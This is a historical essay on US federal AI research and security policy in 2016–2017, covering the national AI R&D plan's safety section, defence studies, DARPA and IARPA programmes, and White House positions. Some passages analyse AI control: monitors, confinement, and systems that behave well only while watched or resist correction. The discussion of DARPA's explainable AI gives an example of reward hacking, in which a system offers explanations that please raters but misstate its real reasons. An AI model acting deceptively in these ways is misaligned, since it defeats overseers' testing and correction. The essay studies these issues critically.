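Under Strategy 1, the task force encouraged research on general AI, which it described as having the flexibility of human intelligence in areas such as language, reasoning, creativity and planning. It said current systems were still far from this. It wrote that there was "no general consensus", but that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away and would take a long, sustained effort. However, the companion report, written by the AI subcommittee that commissioned the plan, had attributed nearly the same estimate to a consensus of private-sector experts.

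The task force's main argument for long-term research was that such research is slow to produce results. The foundations of both the World Wide Web and deep learning, the method behind most recent AI progress, dated from the 1960s. Each took more than thirty years to mature, and companies rarely wait that long. The task force also wanted the United States to remain a world leader in AI, and its figures showed that the country no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning.

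The task force thought a "third wave" of AI might be starting, after a first wave based on hand-written rules and a second based on machine learning. Third-wave systems would explain their answers, accept corrections and handle many kinds of task. The task force presented these abilities as parts of a single development, but a system could become more general without becoming easier to explain or correct. Bostrom was worried about that combination.

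The passage on general AI does not mention any danger or refer the reader to the strategy on safety. An agency could follow it, or Recommendation 13 of the companion report, by paying only for more capable systems. In another part of Strategy 1, which was more useful to people who worried about control, the task force called for theoretical work on why machine learning often succeeds in practice and on which problems AI can and cannot solve. Andrew Critch of MIRI had asked OSTP for something similar, a theory that would let people reason about a very capable machine before they ran it.

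### Safety and security in Strategy 4

The task force began Strategy 4 by saying that people need assurance that an AI system will operate safely, securely and "in a controlled manner" before its use becomes widespread. Citing a defence department presentation from 2015, it gave four reasons why this is difficult:

- The world contains too many situations for anyone to test them all.
- A system that goes on learning after its release may come to behave in ways that nobody predicted.
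- Programmers find it hard to translate human goals into computer instructions, so the system may have a different goal from the one they intended.
- People respond to the same system in different ways, and their responses affect how safe it is.

The third reason, which the task force called "goal misspecification", is the first half of the basic worry about advanced AI. The list does not include the second half, which is that a capable system might work against the people trying to correct it.

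The rest of Strategy 4 has five parts. In the first, the task force wanted systems that could explain their answers, for example by giving doctors the reasons for a diagnosis. It noted that some techniques, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, have explanations built in but are generally less accurate.

The second part is about trust. The task force wrote that people trust complex systems that are transparent, credible, auditable, reliable and recoverable. "Recoverable" means that users can take back control when they want. For example, a driver can turn off cruise control by braking, which works because cruise control cannot anticipate that the driver will brake. The task force did not discuss systems that learn to avoid interruption, which Bostrom's institute had wanted researchers to study.

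The third part is verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. If the news site's specification is "get as many clicks as possible", a program that fills the page with false alarms passes verification but fails validation. The task force also thought that systems working alone for long periods might have to diagnose and repair their own faults.

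The fourth part covers attacks. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or change an object slightly so that the system fails to recognise it. For example, someone can disguise their face to fool a recognition program.

Under Strategy 4, the task force described only one government project at length, a monitoring program that NASA had developed in 2003. The program learned what normal readings from a machine looked like and warned when they changed. NASA used it on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing it in a military transport plane and soon recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The program succeeded in using AI to make spacecraft and aeroplanes safer, but it involved no research on keeping AI itself under control.

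### Systems that modify themselves

The fifth part, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", consists of two sentences totaling fewer than 100 words. In the first, the task force wrote that AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. This is the process behind the proposed intelligence explosion. The task force did not say when this might happen, how likely it was or how far it might go. In the second sentence, it called for research on four things that would help make such systems safe.

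**Self-monitoring architectures** would check whether a system still behaved in line with its designers' original goals. Suppose a program that schedules hospital beds rewrites parts of itself every night. A separate monitor could compare each morning's decisions with what the designers wanted, and raise an alarm if the program began turning away the sickest patients to shorten the average stay. The monitor needs a correct statement of the original goals, which programmers find hard to write. It also has to be protected from the program, which might otherwise rewrite it too.

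**Confinement strategies** would prevent a system's release while people were still evaluating it. Testers might run it on computers with no connection to the outside world. Confinement limits the damage during a test, but Bostrom feared that a system might behave well only while people were watching. Such a system would pass, and the testers would release it. The task force did not mention this problem.

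**Value learning** would let a system infer what its users want. Bostrom's institute had recommended the same topic to OSTP. The task force listed the public responses among its sources but did not credit any particular response for this passage.

**Value frameworks that resist self-modification** would keep a system's goals the same however much it changed its own code. The task force wanted these to be "provably" resistant, meaning that someone could show mathematically that no rewrite would alter the goals. Testing could not show this, because testers cannot examine every future version of the system.

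The last two items depend on each other. If programmers give a system the wrong goal and then make it permanent, the mistake becomes harder to correct. A permanent goal is safe only if it is the right one, or if it includes letting people change it. The order of the research therefore matters, but the task force did not suggest one. It had also just recommended that some systems repair themselves, a modest form of self-modification, without saying how much would be safe.

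A larger gap is that the passage covers only systems that modify themselves. The basic worry also applies to other systems, since a system could resist correction without changing its own code. Value learning and monitoring might each help with such a system, but the task force did not ask for research on it. The task force also left out scalable oversight.

Still, this was a request, in a White House document, for research on the control problem. The task force's citations for Strategy 4 as a whole include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research agenda linked to the Puerto Rico conference, and a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from general AI that Roman Yampolskiy co-wrote. Matheny, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute, may have contributed to this. But the plan does not identify who wrote which part, and other members could have known the same papers.

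### How the two documents fit together

The companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, advised that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy, while the task force listed research that makes most sense if those fears have some basis. The two positions are compatible, since the report also favored research on managing the challenges of longer-term capabilities. The task force named four pieces of research that might address those challenges.

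These research topics fit the report's reasoning to different degrees. Value learning would be useful even if superintelligence never exists, because an ordinary shopping assistant should also learn what its customers want. The same is true of monitoring and, to a lesser extent, of confinement, since engineers already test untrusted software in isolation. But a proof that a system's goals will survive unlimited rewriting of its code would be of little use to anyone who is sure no such system will be built.

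The difference in tone probably comes partly from the documents' different purposes. The report advised the whole government and had to say how much weight the fears deserved. The task force was listing research problems and had no money to divide, so it could add a speculative topic without taking funding from another.

### Whether money followed

The task force had suggested that NITRD consider forming a group to coordinate the agencies' AI research. NITRD formed one in 2018, more than a year after the plan was published. By the end of 2018, Parker had moved to OSTP, and Global Government Forum's *US national AI strategy rethink slated for spring 2019* (2018) reported that a new edition of the plan would include ways of measuring progress towards its goals.

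Budget figures give little evidence of whether spending on long-term safety rose after October 2016. According to Federal Budget IQ (2019), a publication that follows federal spending, the 2019 NITRD budget report was the first to include data on agencies' AI spending, so earlier reports cannot be used to check whether even total AI spending rose. NITRD later published online figures for non-defence AI research, but it divided them by agency and by broad field of computing research, which does not separate work on value alignment from work on, say, protecting software against hackers.

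Even a good overall total could hide a large change in so small a field. Yampolskiy had told OSTP that about 100 people worked full-time on controlling AI. If he was right, one percent of the 2015 budget, or $11 million, would have paid each of them $110,000 for a year. But that amount would have been hard to notice in a budget that was already expected to grow by about $100 million.

Individual programmes are better evidence. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan (2019)*, the updated edition, names two new ones under the strategy on ethics: DARPA's funding of research on AI that can explain itself, and the National Science Foundation's work with Amazon to support research on fairness. The DARPA programme also served the part of Strategy 4 on explanation. Its stated purpose was to help users understand and manage the AI systems then emerging, though it might one day help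 people find a dangerous goal inside a system. Neither programme's description mentions confinement, self-modification or value learning.

NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, published in November 2019, arranges federal projects by strategy, which makes it the most obvious place to look for long-term safety research. But it is not a full list. The news site MeriTalk reported that it covered 23 agencies, and quoted its description of the projects as "highlights" that offered "a glimpse" of federal work. A project's absence would therefore be weak evidence that no agency had paid for it. NITRD's summary emphasises the breadth of federal research, the variety of agencies involved and the breakthroughs they had produced, and does not mention value alignment.

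Only the agencies' records of individual grants and contracts would be certain to show a small award on long-term safety. Finding one would take some judgement, because a search for "value alignment" would miss a robotics project on inferring what a user wants, although that is value learning under another name. A grant to verify software that learns might be meant for aircraft and still produce methods that work on far more capable systems. The same records could show almost no federal work on long-term safety or a fair amount, depending on whether a researcher counted projects by their stated purpose or by their possible use.

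Later classifications do not solve this problem. Since April 2024, NITRD has kept a searchable list of more than 220 federal programmes that support AI research, which users can filter by strategy. But the list shows programmes offered years after the 2016 plan, and its category for Strategy 4 groups long-term safety with reliability and defence against attacks. That category has lasted well. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid and reused text from both earlier editions. An official who wanted to fund research on the control problem could cite the 2016 plan in support, but it is unclear whether any civilian agency funded such research before the end of 2017.

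## 2016 and 2017: the defence and intelligence agencies

The defence department and the intelligence agencies had their own research money, and wanted to use AI as well as study it. In 2016 and 2017 they received three outside reports that bear on advanced AI risk. The reports differed on whether general AI deserved any attention from defence and intelligence officials.

### The Defense Science Board on autonomy

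In November 2014 Frank Kendall, the under secretary of defence for acquisition, technology and logistics, asked the Defense Science Board what was preventing wider use of autonomous systems. The board stopped collecting information in August 2015, seven months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and finished its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) the following June. The Department of Defense released the study in August 2016 with a memo from Kendall, according to Inside Defense (2016).

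The board distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow fixed rules. An autonomous system can put together several courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using information about the world, itself and the situation. The board included software that runs only on a computer, such as a planning program, so its subject was much wider than weapons that select their own targets.

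The Defense Science Board's 2016 "Summer Study on Autonomy" concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Defense Department had to adopt it faster. Companies were leading the technology's development, and adversaries could buy it too. The department already had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of all its aircraft, but people still controlled most of its unmanned systems remotely.

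The board set general AI aside early on, correctly noting that nobody needed to solve general intelligence to build valuable systems for specific purposes. But its table of projected capabilities lists goal definition, judgment, intuition and "general purpose, idea-based reasoning" as capabilities that may be available in the long term. A machine with all of these would be close to general AI. The table gives no dates for these capabilities and has no column for risks.

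The board's main concern was trust. It wanted commanders to be able to tell whether a system was still working within its competence, and to act if it wasn't. One obstacle was that people and machines may have different goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to stay on the normal path down to the runway while the flight computer's goal was to abandon the landing and climb away. The computer was working against the people in charge of it, although it was not defending its goal and had no information that the crew wanted something else. The board thought that better training would help, but that future systems might also need to recognize their operators' goals.

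It said something would go wrong with any autonomous system "sooner or later", so people had to be able to stop or correct the system in time and to read a permanent record of its reasoning afterwards.

The board had more difficulty with systems that keep learning after testers have approved them. It asked how anyone could evaluate a system that changed with every use, or check that it was learning the right things. It suggested testing throughout a system's life, rehearsing missions with mixed teams of people and machines, and giving operators a history of the machine's training, similar to a soldier's service record. Under its proposals, only people could change the mission or the rules of engagement.

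These proposals would be useful for almost any AI system, but the board had in mind a human enemy who jams a drone's communications or feeds it false location signals. It wanted independent teams to attack each design as an enemy would, from the first concept onwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* observed that the board had not examined catastrophic failures in depth.

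Because budgets were tight, the board avoided recommending major new programmes. It proposed ten demonstration projects, including mine-clearing underwater vehicles, and five harder "stretch problems", such as swarms of cheap machines. In his memo, which Inside Defense quoted, Kendall stressed that adversaries were developing autonomous systems quickly and that the United States needed autonomy to keep "a decisive edge".

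### JASON's case against the fears

The department's research and engineering office sponsored the next study, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, dated January 2017. Unlike the Defense Science Board, JASON directly discussed the fears about general AI. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON thought talk of existential threats from AI was "uninformed" at best.

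JASON began by arguing that few researchers worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that they had little money, though the subject fascinated futurists, science fiction writers and the public out of all proportion to its results. The rapid progress, it said, was in systems for particular tasks. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON as finding "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

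JASON also blamed the word "autonomy", which can mean free will or just the ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated sensor readings. Military systems were autonomous only in the second sense. JASON wrote that these systems were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals, according to extracts in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017). It warned the department that phrases like "autonomous weapons" might confuse the public further.

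This is a good answer to someone who sees a drone and thinks of the *Terminator*, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. JASON's evidence was about timing, so it does not support the two headlines, in which scientists rule out a threat to humanity.

JASON also treated advanced AI as dangerous only if it had intentions of its own. The basic worry does not require this, because a capable system could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen score, even if everything JASON wrote about free will is right.

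### JASON's doubts about deep learning

JASON was much more worried about existing AI. It complained that AI researchers had not dealt systematically with what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and how easy a system is to debug or attack. It was unclear whether the usual methods of checking software would work on deep (many-layered) neural networks.

An engineer can usually fix an error in an ordinary program by finding the faulty instructions and rewriting them. A neural network stores what it has learned across millions of adjustable settings, so if it mistakes a bus for a tank, there may be no single setting to correct. Retraining it on more pictures of buses may fix that mistake and introduce another. JASON called the networks "almost unknowably intricate" and wrote that people had little intuition about how they fail and even less established engineering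 practice for dealing with the failures.

JASON considered this a potential obstacle to the department's use of AI, particularly in lethal systems, where someone has to answer for mistakes. It doubted that anyone knew how to certify current systems, but was confident that fears about more capable ones were misplaced. These positions are consistent if general AI is far enough away for engineers to solve the certification problem first. But JASON had also noted that the successes of neural networks since 2010 were "unforeseen".

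JASON advised the department to keep its spending on general AI "modest" and to concentrate on AI that helps people do their jobs. It also wanted the department to:

- support a discipline of AI engineering, with particular attention to the ilities
- label and save its large collections of operational data for research
- give its researchers shared access to powerful computers for training.

To describe how an engineering discipline matures from craft to commercial practice, JASON used the same model that the National Science and Technology Council had used in October. A modest budget for general AI left the department with little reason to pay for research on controlling such systems, though it would not have slowed the field much, since DeepMind and OpenAI had private money.

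### Jason Matheny and IARPA

IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, took the subject more seriously. He had trained in public health and economics, founded a charity that promotes meat grown from cells, and worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before joining IARPA in 2009. In 2007 he published a paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Using defence against asteroids as his worked example, he argued that it may be worth spending a lot of money to prevent even a very unlikely extinction, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

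An official who reasons this way would not treat JASON's point that general AI was a small field with few results as decisive. The point might even count in favour of spending, since a little extra money goes further in a small field.

IARPA's research programmes under Matheny show little sign of this reasoning. One of the largest, MICrONS, set out in 2016 to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, partly to make machine learning work more like a brain. This was research to make AI more capable, and arguably more general. IARPA's best-known programme on the security of AI itself, TrojAI, looks for hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a trained system, but it started only in 2019. No IARPA programme from before 2018 appears to have had the control problem as its stated subject.

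This has ordinary explanations. IARPA's programmes had to serve the intelligence agencies, and Matheny needed programme managers who wanted to run them. He could commission a policy study much more easily than he could create a research field.

### The Belfer Center study

Harvard's Belfer Center published that study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in July 2017. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it on IARPA's behalf, and Allen answered Reddit users' questions about it (Nextgov, *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change*, 2017). Allen and Chan argued that progress in AI would change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They also looked at how the US government had managed those four technologies.

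They judged policy by three goals: keeping the United States ahead in the technology, supporting its peaceful and commercial use, and reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Allen and Chan concluded from the nuclear case that radical technology leads governments to consider radical policies. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, a year after using atomic bombs in war. Allen and Chan expected governments to consider similar measures for AI.

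Allen and Chan drew a gloomier lesson from aviation, where an international agreement of 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons and other aircraft but did not prevent the air war of 1914. They thought armed forces would find AI just as hard to resist, so they rejected a general ban as unrealistic and recommended managing the competition. They also recalled that Britain had sold jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied the engines for a fighter that later fought Britain's allies in Korea. A government that promotes a technology may therefore have to restrict some sales of it.

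Biological weapons were a more hopeful precedent. The United States had developed them for years but gave them up in 1969. As they became cheaper and simpler to make, they would have helped weak states more than a superpower with nuclear weapons, so restraint was in the American interest. Allen and Chan thought the government should similarly ask which uses of AI would help its enemies more than the United States.

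Computers are the closest of the four to AI, and they show the limits of the nuclear comparison. Inspectors would find it much harder to look for a program than for a uranium enrichment plant, because someone can copy a program in minutes and use it for both civilian and military work. A treaty limiting AI would therefore be difficult to verify even if every government wanted one.

Across the four cases, Allen and Chan found that safety improved when the government made a particular organisation responsible for it and gave that organisation money, skilled staff and enough authority to win arguments with other officials. They recommended that the defence department and the intelligence agencies set up dedicated AI safety organisations. They thought DARPA should fund fail-safe designs and systems that trade some performance for safety. They also wanted the National Security Council and the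 defence and state departments to study which uses of AI the country should try to restrict by treaty. Other agencies, they thought, should look for ways to counter forged recordings and images.

Allen and Chan's safety proposals were firmer than those in the White House report of October 2016, which had asked AI professionals to develop safety engineering but gave no federal agency the job. Most of their proposals were about accidents and misuse involving narrow AI, but they also wrote that general AI and especially superintelligence might "pose a potentially existential threat to humanity". They described the hypotheses behind this claim as speculative but plausible, in a sentence that The Washington Times (2017) quoted.

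This conclusion and JASON's, from six months earlier, could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a threat can be plausible while nothing in current research suggests that it is near. JASON was advising the department on which research to fund, and an area with little progress looks like a poor investment. Allen and Chan were considering what the government should prepare for, which depends partly on how bad the outcome would be.

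The study's goals can conflict, however. A country that wants to stay ahead has a reason to field a system before its testers are satisfied, especially if it thinks a rival is about to do so. Some recommendations serve both leadership and safety, such as spending on "counter-AI" (defeating an enemy's AI systems and protecting one's own). But an official with only enough money for either faster development or more testing would still have had to choose between them.

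Neither the defence department nor the intelligence agencies appear to have set up a dedicated AI safety organisation by the end of 2017. The department created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, mainly to speed up its use of AI. Allen later became the centre's director of strategy and policy.

### What DARPA tried to make safe

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems attacked and defended software without human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, repair its own copies without breaking them, and show that it could exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies. A system called Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then competed against teams of human hackers and came last.

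The challenge was meant to protect ordinary software, such as the programs that run banks and power stations, because people often take months to find and repair a flaw. It was not meant to make AI safe, though it might help a little with confinement, since an AI system trying to escape an isolated computer would need flaws to exploit. But a machine that can find flaws to repair can also find them for an attack, and the Defense Science Board had imagined such a system conducting a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons".

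DARPA announced its explainable AI programme the same month and began it in 2017. The programme was meant to keep people from trusting AI too much or too little. For example, if a program marks a car in a video as suspicious, an intelligence analyst needs to know whether the program reacted to the driver's behaviour or to a shadow. DARPA paid researchers to build systems that give reasons and to test whether those reasons helped users. Some of the problems involved analysing data, as in this example, and others involved the decisions of simulated autonomous vehicles.

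An explanation can satisfy the user without giving the real reason for a decision. If someone trained a system to produce explanations that analysts rate highly, it could earn high ratings by mentioning the driver even when it had reacted to the shadow, which would be reward hacking. If a more capable system had a goal its developers didn't intend, its explanations would be useful only if they reported what actually determined its decisions.

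DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme came closest to what the Defense Science Board and JASON had asked for. It covered vehicles and other physical machines with parts that keep learning, so their original tests stop being enough. DARPA wanted to keep updating the evidence of safety while the machine was in use. For an unmanned boat, engineers would first work out the conditions in which its steering was safe. A monitor would compare the actual sea and traffic with those conditions, and if the boat left them, a simpler and better-understood controller could take over.

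This depends on engineers being able to define safe behaviour. For a boat, they can specify a minimum distance from other ships. They would have much more trouble specifying what the news site should never do to its readers, and a general AI could act in far more ways than either. DARPA invited proposals only in August 2017, so the programme could have produced little by the end of that year.

All three programmes dealt with problems that existed in 2016, and none dealt with systems that resist correction. The last two could reasonably count as the basic engineering that Amodei had recommended in Pittsburgh as a first step.

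### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, issued a memo setting up a team to bring machine learning into military operations quickly. The team became known as Project Maven. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the team's first job was to get software that could pick out objects such as vehicles and people in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. The software was in use in the Middle East by December.

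Maven matched several of the recommendations JASON had made that January. The team labelled the department's own data, arranged the computing power to train on it, and used AI to help human analysts. Work may not have been following JASON, since officials had known about the backlog of video for years. But the department found it much easier to act on advice about using AI than on advice about its reliability, and Maven had software in a war zone before Assured Autonomy had properly started.

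The program labelled video but did not select or attack targets, and people still decided what to do with the results. The main danger was that an ordinary labelling error might mislead an analyst and contribute to a mistaken strike. JASON had warned about this kind of failure, in a network whose mistakes nobody could fully predict.

Foreign competition made speed look more important as 2017 went on. In July, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and less than two months later Vladimir Putin announced Russia's ambitions in the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) opens with these events. According to the 2019 edition, AI was already part of US military operations in Iraq and Syria.

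### Recommendation 23

The last recommendation in the White House report of October 2016 was that the government complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The policy would apply to every agency and be consistent with international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight. The word "complete" implies that officials had already begun work on the policy.

A policy for the whole government could have filled gaps in Directive 3000.09, which binds only the defence department. The directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has carried out its own drone strikes. It also excludes systems for cyberspace operations, where machines had just attacked each other in the Cyber Grand Challenge. A government-wide policy would also have given American diplomats one position to defend abroad.

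No administration appears to have published a government-wide policy. Nextgov reported in August 2017 that Allen thought the White House had yet to address the military implications of AI. That was slightly unfair, since the October report had a section on weapons, but he is unlikely to have said it if a government-wide policy had come out in the meantime. The defence department made minor changes to its directive in May 2017 but kept the main rules. When governments met in Geneva that November for their first formal talks on autonomous weapons, the United States still relied on the directive to explain its approach.

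The government could have finished a secret policy, but that would have defeated much of the purpose because other countries and the public would not have known the rules. The directive that replaced 3000.09 in 2023 is also a defence department document, and it still does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency.

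## August 2016 to December 2017: two presidents and the fate of the recommendations

In August 2016, while the AI subcommittee was still working on its report, President Obama gave his own view of advanced AI risk in an interview with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*. Obama was guest-editing the magazine's November issue. MIT News dates the online edition to 12 October, the day the White House released the subcommittee's report.

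### Obama's case for benchmarks

According to Inverse, Obama distinguished specialised (or narrow) AI from generalised AI, which he associated with science fiction. He thought specialised AI was already used in medicine, transport and the electricity supply, mostly without people noticing. In the extracts in Futurism's *Obama*, he said specialised AI could make the economy much more productive but could also hold down wages and increase inequality. He thought generalised AI was still "a reasonably long way away".

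He described his instruction to his national security team as "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile governments and groups that might use AI to break into computer systems. He saw this as ordinary cybersecurity work against better-equipped attackers. He introduced the instruction with "I think", so he may have been summing up his attitude rather than quoting an order.

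Obama wanted some preparation for general AI. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, he said there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out". He added that it might never come.

He also said that "all of us" had spoken to people like Elon Musk who worried about superintelligent machines. This fits Musk's later claim that he had met Obama to talk about AI, and suggests they met before the end of August 2016, though they may have discussed other subjects too.

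Obama's benchmarks are much the same as the milestones in the October report, and have the same weakness, since the warning may come too late. His timescale of three to five decades is also at least seven presidential terms, and the report did not discuss how to keep watching for milestones over that long a period. Recommendation 10 gave the job to a subcommittee that any new administration could neglect, and the first change of president was three months away.

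### The December report on jobs

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) came out on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. Staff from the Council of Economic Advisers, OSTP and three other White House offices wrote it. The October report had recommended such a study by the end of the year, according to the White House's online summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Officials therefore carried out at least one of the October report's 23 recommendations on time.

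The team expected AI to raise productivity, but also to eliminate some jobs and change the skills that employers wanted. Estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent, partly because researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University classified whole occupations and arrived at 47 percent. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, arrived at 9 percent. They reasoned that machines take over tasks, and that most jobs combine tasks of several kinds.

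The White House economists used a version of the second method to study self-driving vehicles. For each driving occupation, they estimated how much of the work was something other than driving. School bus drivers also look after children, so the economists judged that self-driving buses threatened only 30 to 40 percent of their roughly 506,000 jobs. For drivers of heavy lorries, the figure was 80 to 100 percent. Across six occupations, the economists estimated that the technology might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, more than half of them in heavy lorries. They did not subtract new jobs that self-driving vehicles might create, and they said the changes could take decades.

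Even the higher estimates do not necessarily mean mass unemployment. About 6 percent of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, but employers usually create slightly more jobs over the same period. However, the team cited research showing that displaced workers still earned at least 10 percent less than before, even ten or more years later. It wanted more investment in AI, better education and training, and more help for workers who had to change jobs. In 2014, the United States had spent 0.1 percent of its national income on such help, while other OECD countries spent 0.6 percent on average.

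The team did consider AI that could replace most human work, in a box of about a page headed "The End of Work?". They wrote that earlier machines replaced muscle power or sped up particular tasks, while AI might reproduce intelligence itself. People could then run out of things they do better than machines. If the economy no longer needed much human labour, society might have to distribute income by some means other than wages. The team called this scenario speculative and said they had included it "to foster discussion".

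It proposed very little for that case and did not suggest how people might live without wages. A single sentence near the end, under the heading "Preparing for all contingencies", said that unusually large job losses would probably call for a "more aggressive" response, such as job creation or a stronger safety net.

An AI system that could do most human work would be close to general AI, but "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" treated it entirely as an economic problem. The report came closest to the control problem in a list of jobs that AI might create, which suggested that people might have to supervise learning machines to make sure they did "not diverge from originally intended uses". The covering letter again said that machines were unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, though the October wording had been "very unlikely". John Holdren and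 Megan Smith signed both letters, but three economic and domestic policy officials also signed the second, and the change may be no more than editing.

The December report handled uncertainty differently from the October report. Its claim that most of its proposals would be worthwhile whatever AI's effects resembled the October report's argument that the same policies made sense whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. But the December report also said that nobody could make specific predictions, that officials therefore had to prepare for a range of outcomes, and that the worst ones would need different policies. The same reasoning, applied to superintelligence, would have led to some planning in case the fears were right.

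Six weeks after Donald Trump won the election, the team described the economic effects of AI as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

### A smaller science office

OSTP shrank quickly after Trump took office in January 2017. The Congressional Research Service counted 36 people there on 17 July, compared with 117 in March 2016. Some press reports put the Obama-era figure at 135, perhaps because they counted on a different date.

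Between March 2016 and July 2017, OSTP's biggest loss was among people on loan from other agencies, whose number fell from 56 to 15. Nearly all of the political appointees and temporary staff also left. Career staff fell only from 18 to 14, so The New Republic's *Can the White House Office of Science Survive Trump?* was wrong to report in spring 2017 that scores of them had left.

The comparison is a little unfair to Trump, since it sets the end of Obama's administration against the start of his. Obama's OSTP had also started with fewer borrowed staff than it ended with, about 30 counting fellows and similar temporary appointments. But Trump's had even fewer after six months. Money does not explain the difference, because Trump's budget request for OSTP was only $11,000 below the existing level. His White House could have borrowed more people at little cost to OSTP, as Obama's had done.

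No director had been nominated, so Ted Wackler, a career civil servant, was acting director of OSTP and also led the National Science and Technology Council. The president's council of outside science advisers, which had worked on big data in 2014, had dissolved. That July, the Congressional Research Service asked OSTP for a current organisation chart. The office could not provide one and said its structure was "evolving and streamlining".

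The losses were worst in the part of the office that had worked on AI. The chief technology officer's staff fell from 24 before the election to one by the end of March, according to a New York Times article quoted in SEJ's *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics*. This group had run the workshops, read the public's responses and supplied two of the AI subcommittee's three named officers, Ed Felten and Terah Lyons. The third, Michael Garris, worked outside the White House and did not depend on it for his job.

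Trump's first appointment to the technology staff was Michael Kratsios, previously chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel. He became deputy chief technology officer and, as Eos put it, the public face of OSTP. The office later regained some staff. It had about 50 people when Scientific American reported on it that winter, and Kratsios had said in November that he wanted about 60. A White House official told CBS News that the office now concentrated on technology, science and national security. AI could fit under any of these, so the smaller staff did not in itself mean the White House had lost interest in it.

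### "Not even on my radar screen"

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin made the best-known remark about AI by a Trump official in 2017. At a public event on 24 March, the journalist Mike Allen asked him how AI would affect the workforce. Mnuchin said that AI taking over American jobs was so far away that it was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen suggested seven years, Mnuchin replied that he thought it was "50 to 100 more years", according to Gizmodo Australia. He probably had no particular forecast in mind. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017), the host's own account, adds that he was "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future.

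Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared these views to climate change denial. Murray (2017), in *Give Mnuchin a Break*, disagreed after watching the recording. He thought Mnuchin was using "artificial intelligence" to mean human-like general intelligence, which many experts believed was at least 50 years away. Murray also pointed out that Mnuchin had twice called for investment in education and training, and that most economists share Mnuchin's belief that labour-saving machines raise productivity and therefore wages. Mnuchin's example was a robot that folds towels and frees people for better work.

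Murray was probably right about the definition. Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017) reports that Mnuchin did not count self-driving cars as AI, because they used "real technology we have today". But this helps his case less than it seems to, because Allen had asked about jobs, and three months earlier White House economists had estimated that self-driving vehicles might threaten more than two million of them. By limiting AI to machines that did not exist yet, Mnuchin left out the technology most relevant to the question.

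If Mnuchin did mean general AI, he expected it no earlier than 2067, much later than many of the researchers in the survey cited by the October report. He and the committee agreed that general AI should have little effect on current policy, but the committee wanted officials to keep watching for it, which Obama had called prudent. Mnuchin was a member of the Cabinet but was not responsible for AI policy, and his answer at a breakfast-style interview did not commit the government to anything. Still, nothing in his answer suggests that he had heard of the milestones.

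### AI as a field of competition

The Trump administration first set priorities for federal research in a memo of 17 August 2017, in which Kratsios and Mick Mulvaney, the budget director, told agencies what to emphasise in their 2019 budget requests. The main headings were military superiority, security, prosperity, energy and health. The memo listed machine learning and autonomous systems, along with gene editing and quantum computing, among the emerging technologies that would help the economy. It told agencies to concentrate on basic and early-stage research and leave later development to companies.

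This was close to the economic argument behind Recommendation 13. An agency could have cited the memo to support a grant for basic work on machine learning, including work on why it fails. But Kratsios and Mulvaney did not ask for research on AI safety or value alignment. The White House later listed the memo on its AI website as part of its record on research.

Trump published his first National Security Strategy on 18 December. It listed AI among the emerging technologies that the country should prioritise for its economy and security, and said that the field was progressing rapidly, citing self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as examples. It also warned that rivals would combine personal and commercial data with AI to strengthen their intelligence work. It did not mention general AI, superintelligence or loss of control.

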